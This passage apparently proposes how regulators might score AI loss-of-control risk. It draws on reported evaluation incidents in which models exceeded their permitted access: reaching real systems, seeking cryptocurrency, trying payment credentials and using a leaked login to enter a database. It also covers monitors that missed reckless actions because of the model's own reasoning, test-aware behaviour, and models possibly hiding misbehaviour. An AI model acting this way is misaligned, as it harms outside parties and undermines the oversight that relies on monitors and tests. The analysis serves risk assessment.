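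After publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its own run piece by piece, the model judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly judged the system to be real for only about 1% of its actions.

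The two models also responded to different warnings. Stronger hints that the internet was real didn't significantly change what Mythos 5 did, though an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Opus 4.7 had already recognized the company was real, but assumed that it was allowed to access the site. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut that share to zero. A single number for a model's "tendency" would hide these differences, even though they point to different safeguards.

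Gebru and Bender argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that such hacking incidents were security failures, and that talk of rogue models shifts the blame from companies to their products. They have a point about the open connection, which the models were not responsible for. But Opus 4.7 also had the evidence it needed to stop and didn't. A stepwise score can include both the open connection and the model's failure to stop.

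### What a new score would change

For a single test run, the calculation is

chance of real harm = chance of an open connection × chance the model then acts harmfully × chance nothing stops it

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 test environments has an open connection and that nothing stops the model. For the middle term, we can use the rates from Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Over 10,000 test runs, we would then expect about eight incidents with Mythos 5 and about three with either newer model.

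Those rates are probably too high for ordinary tests, because in these tests the only solution lay outside the permitted systems and an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The real cases don't give a reliable rate either. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three incidents, which covered six runs, or one run in 23,500. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found only the same four incidents, or one run in 69 million. Neither total is the right denominator, because we need the number of runs that really had a connection.

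The risk level still changes a lot. Nobody was injured, so an assessor could borrow the EU scale for other harm and might put stolen data and a deleted account at level 2. The risk was low with zero exposure, but if the developer now expects several such incidents a year, the yearly risk is serious.

The new score shouldn't raise every step equally. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with others, hid their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command it used didn't work. The cases are therefore strong evidence about exposure and recklessness, but weak evidence that a model would resist being shut down.

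In this calculation, better isolation could help more than a better model. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.6, while making open connections ten times rarer cuts it by a factor of 10. But isolation doesn't help when testers need the connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Exposure was certain in that case, so the score would depend on the model's behaviour and on who was watching.

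The problem of linked steps also applies to monitoring. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Suppose a model acts recklessly once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor normally misses 1 in 50 such cases. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 50,000 chance per task of an undetected reckless act, which is a high risk if the harm is fatal. But if the reasoning that causes the reckless act also makes the monitor miss it every time, the chance is 1 in 1,000, which raises the risk level to serious.

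### When a model thinks it is in a test

A model that detects a test may behave better in it, which makes the risk score too low. Suppose a model never acts harmfully when it detects a test, but does so 1% of the time otherwise. If it detects 90% of tests, the evaluation will show a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

The incidents suggest the opposite problem, that tests can overstate the risk. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. Suppose a model acts harmfully 40% of the time when it thinks a situation is fake, and never otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests as fake, the evaluation will show a rate of 32%. In real use, it might mistake reality for a simulation only once in 1,000 tasks, so the true rate would be 1 in 2,500. The test result would be 800 times too high, but the remaining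 risk would still be real, as the incident affecting PyPI's users shows.

Assessors therefore can't correct for test recognition by always moving the score in one direction. They could record separate harm rates for runs in which the model writes that it is in a test, writes that the situation is real, or mentions neither. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model has recognised, as Mythos 5 showed, but comparing these rates would at least indicate whether the measured rate might be too high or too low.

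METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A ladder that passes more tests is a better ladder, but a model that does so could be either better behaved or better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell which.

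### Ranking systems by agency and access

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, a regulator could rank systems by what they can do and what they can access. *The AI Risk Matrix* (Campbell and Siegel, 2025), a blog post from Scale AI, proposes three tiers. Tools work within set limits, agents pursue goals and adapt, and collectives are groups of agents that interact with little human oversight. The same model can move from tool to agent when someone gives it a web browser and the ability to run code.

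This approach has an advantage over a capability threshold because the tier depends on how people set up the model as well as on its test results. Inspectors can also check for a browser more easily than they can estimate a one-in-a-million chance. But the ranking doesn't reliably match the risk. A banking assistant that an attacker could trick into transferring money is one of the examples of a tool, so it would rank below an agent that plays games on an isolated computer. Most frontier models can also work as agents, so the middle tier would be crowded.

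Scoring agency separately from access would help. A simple access scale could have four levels: the model only writes text, runs code on an isolated machine, reaches the internet, or holds credentials and money. The developer might then have to add safeguards at each level, with stricter ones for models that can work alone for longer.

The incidents show why the scale must use the access a system could obtain, not just the access its developer intended. Mythos 5 was meant to be at the second level but was at the third. It then looked for cryptocurrency, tried to use payment credentials and eventually used a leaked login to get into a database. A capable model can raise its own access level, so agency and access aren't fully independent.

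Agents that interact also need to be scored as a group. Chin notes that nobody may be able to trace the harm from their interaction to any one of them. A regulator that scored each agent separately could find nothing wrong with any of them and miss the danger.

### Acting when the evidence is poor

Product authorities already have a rule for unknown risks. Under PRISM, an assessor first records whether uncertainty is low, medium or high, and it is often high for novel products. The UK government then allows precautionary action if significant uncertainty about the extent of the risk cannot be resolved within a reasonable time and the potential harm is significant.

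Loss of control easily meets the harm condition for using precaution, but whether it meets the uncertainty condition depends on the step. A developer can quickly check whether a test machine has an internet connection, but nobody can soon find out how likely a runaway model is to cause mass deaths. The UK government doesn't let assessors use precaution as a substitute for evidence they could get. Its example is a choking hazard, where an expert could help to estimate how often a child would put the product in their mouth. By the same logic, a regulator should ask for the evidence Anthropic redacted before concluding that the pace of Anthropic's research can't be known.

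Precaution can also keep a useful product off the market. Every frontier model would probably meet both conditions, so precaution can justify a minimum set of safeguards for all of them but can't rank them.

Another way to act without a probability is to set a rule about failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a safety goal from established practice that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A similar rule for AI could require that no single mistake lets a model attack an outside system. The hacking exercises would have broken this rule, because Anthropic had turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests and one misconfiguration was enough to allow an attack. An inspector could check for a second barrier without estimating how often the first one fails.

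### Presuming a serious risk above a set capability

A regulator could also presume that any model above a certain level of autonomy poses a serious risk, as product authorities do for some toys and electrical goods. The developer could rebut this by showing that the model can't reach real systems. After the 2026 incidents, a statement that the test environment has no internet access shouldn't be enough. The developer should have to try to break out of the environment and report the result.

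The EU's current product rule wouldn't support such a presumption, because we don't have the kind of evidence about autonomy that we have about small parts in toys. The regulator would have to rely on precaution instead and state openly that it is doing so.

It would also need a line that assessors can apply. With a line at a 40-hour horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it if cheating counts as failure and above it otherwise. The line would also become outdated quickly, because at the recent pace, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would have a successor above it in less than seven months. OpenAI has so far avoided this choice by setting no levels for general autonomy.

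### Whether rough numbers help

Rough numbers can be useful because some conclusions hold despite large errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date on which models cross a threshold by only about four months. A regulator could allow for that by setting the threshold lower.

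A regulator can also use rough numbers to see which errors matter, which isn't possible with only the words "wide uncertainty". For example, the estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up by 1.3 to 3 times is very uncertain, but a yearly review of its models would come too late anywhere in that range.

One objection to scoring autonomy by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is that tests differ from real work. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates based on METR's chart for tasks that models complete 80% of the time are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that in Google's. Even if both horizons grow equally fast, a gap that large puts real work about 18 months behind the tests, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. This matters for loss of control because operating on unfamiliar systems would probably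 be more like messy real work than a tidy test.

The units can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measurements have also become more sensitive to analytical choices as models solve more of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

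People also tend to remember a number and forget its caveats. With cheating excluded, METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol is 13 to 11,400 hours, but "71 hours" is much easier to repeat. If a law attached duties to that figure, companies would argue about how to count cheating instead of whether the model is safe.

The objections are strongest against a single probability of catastrophe, which looks precise but hides which step has the weakest estimate. They apply less to estimates for separate steps, such as how often a test environment has an open connection or how often a monitor misses a reckless action, because developers can check and correct them. An assessor could therefore score the scenario only up to and including the step where a model runs on outside systems without permission, and give no estimate for the chance of mass deaths after that.
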